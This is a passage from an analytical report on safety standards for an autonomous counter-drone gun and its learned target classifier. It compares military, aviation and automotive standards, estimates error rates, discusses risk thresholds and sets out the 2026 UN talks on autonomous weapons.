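| Can it fire at the wrong target? | Required, as a hazard to assess (4.3) | Absent (1.2) | Advised, mainly for bad position data (3.3.11) | Advised (DSP-6, DSP-14) | Required (1.2) |
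| What happens outside the operating envelope? | Required in general terms (4.3.2) | Absent (1.2) | Advised: describe the envelope and limits (3.5.5) | Advised: set bounds (section 3.3.2) | Required for time and area (1.2) |
| Can an enemy deceive it? | Absent | Absent (1.2) | Advised: check that inputs are reasonable (4.6.7) | Advised for false commands (PSP-5, DSP-2) | Required: test against adaptive enemies (1.2) |
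| Will operators rely on it too much? | Required in general terms (4.3.2) | Absent (1.2) | Advised for displays and alerts (4.7) | Advised (OSP-6, DSP-15) | Required: clear controls and training (1.2) |
| Is it still safe after an update? | Required (4.3.8) | Absent for the classifier (1.2) | Advised (4.11, 4.12.9) | Advised (PSP-4) | Required (section 3) |
| May it learn in service? | Absent by name, though 4.3.8 covers changes | Absent (1.2) | Advised against, in effect (4.1.2) | Advised against for safety functions until validated (DSP-13) | Required to test it as a change (section 3) |
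| Is it safe alongside other systems? | Required if the contract names Task 209 | Absent (1.2) | Advised (3.3.11) | Advised (DSP-5, PSP-7) | Only through realistic testing (section 3) |

The entry for AOP-52 on learning in service is an inference. NATO wants engineers to write every software change in source code and compile it before it goes into operational equipment. A weapon that adjusted its own parameters in service could not meet that condition.

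"Required" gives weaker assurance in some rows than in others. The requirements on accidental firing lead to switches, stops and fuzes that engineers can verify. Those on engaging the wrong target lead to a hazard record and a test plan, but MIL-STD-882E has no suitable tasks for a learned classifier, and Directive 3000.09 sets no acceptable error rate. A program can therefore satisfy both documents with evidence that supports an error rate no better than 1 in 670 crewed aircraft.

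The standards cover deception least. None of the 36 precepts in the 2021 guide mentions false sensor data, such as the fake transponder replies that could fool the classifier. The Directive requires tests against adaptive enemies, but these would include fake replies only if the testers thought of them. If the contract called for them, civil aviation and British defense standards would add evidence about data and a connected safety argument, but they would not specify which enemy deceptions to test either.

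### Mishap, performance failure or legal matter?

The documents also differ in what they mean by "safety". Under the fuze rules, a shell is safe if it does not arm or explode too early. In MIL-STD-882E, safety concerns accidental harm from the whole system. Directive 3000.09 covers unintended engagements, which can include harm beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

Suppose the operator fires at what he believes is a drone and kills a civilian in an ultralight. He meant to fire but not to kill anyone. The US Department of Defense lists firing on unintended targets as an example of a mishap, so this death is a mishap under the 2021 guide. MIL-STD-882E supports the same classification, particularly since the 2023 change that added civilian harm.

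But the guide could also lead to one team handling a misidentification and another handling the gap in training data that caused it. It lists "erroneous target discrimination" as a safety concern but puts differences between training data and real mission data under performance concerns. The death in the ultralight case would involve both, because the classifier misidentified the aircraft after seeing too few like it in training.

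Lawyers would have a separate question, whether the crew reasonably believed that the object was a drone and took the precautions they could. The three inquiries could all end without anyone correcting the gun:

| Inquiry | What it asks | A possible finding (hypothetical) | What could stay uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Did a hazard control fail? | The fuze, interlocks and monitor all worked | The classifier, if the board treats its errors as a performance matter |
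| Performance | Does the gun meet its requirements? | It stopped 95% of drones, and one error does not prove that the error rate is too high | The high error rate for ultralights |
| Legal | Did the crew act lawfully? | The crew reasonably trusted the label | The label |

It makes most sense to treat the death as a mishap and have the other two inquiries report to the owner of the hazard that led to it. Calling it a mishap means somebody has to estimate how likely another is, but it does not excuse the crew or settle the legal question. In the American system, the owner should be the office of the official who accepted the risk of firing on crewed aircraft, and that office should have to reopen that decision. In the British system, the owner would be the duty holder.

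If a commander attacks a real military target expecting that the attack may kill people nearby, the law of war governs whether he may do it, and the resulting civilian deaths are not mishaps. Improving the classifier would not change whether the attack is lawful. Before any deaths occur, a program should define in its hazard analysis which ones would count as mishaps, because afterward each office will have a reason to prefer a different label.

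### Borrowing from cars

Two standards for cars address harm from a machine that is working as built. One of them, ISO 21448 (2022), covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise when no part has broken but a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for a situation, or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. Confusing ultralights with drones would be a known hazard once testers had found it, while helicopters with their transponders off were an unknown one.

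Nobody can list unknown situations, but statisticians can estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose the gun logs 10,000 crewed aircraft in 250 days, and engineers group them by type, light, distance and transponder state. Twelve of the groups contain just one aircraft. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next aircraft belongs to a group nobody has seen is about

12 / 10,000 = 0.12%.

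That is 12 times the permitted error rate of 1 in 10,000. Even if the classifier made no errors in familiar situations, it would reach the permitted rate by mislabeling one in 12 of the unfamiliar aircraft. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the log and that the groups capture the differences that matter.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products such as driverless cars. It lists many things the case must consider, and requires independent assessment and *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. For the gun, the indicator could be the number of friendly flights labelled as drones. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and 40 aircraft pass each day, the chance of two or more errors in 30 days is less than 1%, so the safety case should be reopened if two occur in a month.

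These standards would fill gaps in the table, particularly on wrong targets, the envelope and updates, but they were not written for weapons. ISO 21448 leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so it does not deal with an enemy who looks for the unknown situations. A car in trouble can usually slow down or pull over, but the gun has no equally safe fallback. UL 4600 is mainly for products without a human driver, while the gun's safety case depends heavily on an operator. It also sets no acceptable level of risk, so the military would still have to choose one.

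### Does military AI get an easier standard?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI is heading for weaker risk thresholds than those applied to earlier safety-critical technology. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and they focus mainly on foundation models, which are large models trained for general tasks.

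Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide which to accept, and that they use a race with China to justify lower standards.

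They also accuse the companies of taking over the vocabulary of safety engineering. They say Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already set. They object in the same way to general benchmarks, since aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design and would not accept a score for "vehicles" in general. They are right about benchmarks, because the base would learn almost nothing about how the system handles ultralights at dusk from a high score on a public image benchmark.

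Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels as an example of thresholds that engineers can check:

| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 1 | 1% to 10% |

If each passing aircraft counts as a demand on the classifier, the gun's requirement of 1 in 10,000 lies on the border between levels 3 and 4. Its test results of 1 in 670 (about 0.15%) are only good enough for level 2, and they don't establish even that level on their own, because a claim to a level also depends on how engineers developed the system.

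They reject average human performance as the threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This conflicts with Missy Cummings's proposal to certify weapons that outperform people. The average can mislead. Suppose human gunners misidentify 2 in 1,000 aircraft of every type, while the classifier misidentifies 1 in 1,000 overall but makes all its errors on ultralights, which are 5% of the traffic. The classifier halves total errors, but an ultralight pilot's risk of being misidentified rises from 0.2% to 2%. A comparison with people is still useful if the program makes it for each type of aircraft.

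It is harder to argue that thresholds are weaker for a narrow, frozen classifier, which goes through the same risk matrix as any other American weapon software. But officials can accept a Serious or High risk when evidence is missing, and outsiders rarely learn what rate they accepted. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026, calls for protections in the 2027 defense bill. Including them would at least move part of the decision to an elected body, as Starr wanted.

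The main reply is that delay also kills people, which is why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that delay be treated as an operational risk. Suppose drones kill three people a month at the base and the gun would prevent four-fifths of those deaths. Waiting two years for 30,000 recordings would result in about 58 preventable deaths. If the base instead used the gun for 20 hours a year, the classifier would mislabel an average of about 0.1 crewed aircraft over those two years, assuming an error rate of 1 in 670. For that gun, it would be wrong to insist on the full requirement before any use, provided that the attacks happen within those 20 hours a year.

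The same argument for speed can justify fielding a gun that kills more people than it saves if the assumed error rate is too low. If recordings from the same flight are all labeled correctly or all labeled incorrectly, the tests show only that the error rate is below about 3%. At 3%, a gun that stayed in engagement mode all day could mislabel 1.2 aircraft a day. Even if the operator caught 90% of the errors, the gun would shoot down between three and four aircraft a month. With two people in each, it would kill about seven people a month while saving fewer than three. The argument therefore supports early, restricted use only if the program also measures the error rate, which a hurried program is most likely to skip.

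It also matters who bears the risk. The soldiers on the base benefit from the gun, while a civilian pilot gains nothing and has not agreed to the risk. A single total of lives saved does not show that difference, so the approving official should see the figures for each group.

### What the UN conference decided

International rules might eventually set a common minimum, but none on autonomous weapons is close to being agreed. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by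 the end of 2026.

About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention makes decisions by consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal treaty negotiations failed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

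The conference therefore gives the gun's makers no agreed test, no measure of predictability and no rule on when a retrained classifier needs another review. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a more definite proposal. According to Anews, it wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Because the gun targets drones, in the veto arrangement it would face restrictions, or a ban if it counted as unpredictable.

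The frozen classifier is predictable in one sense, because the same recording always produces the same score. Its error rate is also predictable within the tested envelope, as far as the tests support it. But nobody can say in advance how it will label a particular aircraft unlike any in its data. If negotiators take "predictable" to mean repeatable outputs, nearly every frozen model will pass, but if they mean that engineers must foresee each decision, hardly any learned classifier will. The experts have until 2028 to write a workable rule. It would require a measured error rate within a stated envelope, a way to detect when the weapon has left that envelope, and new tests after a material change.
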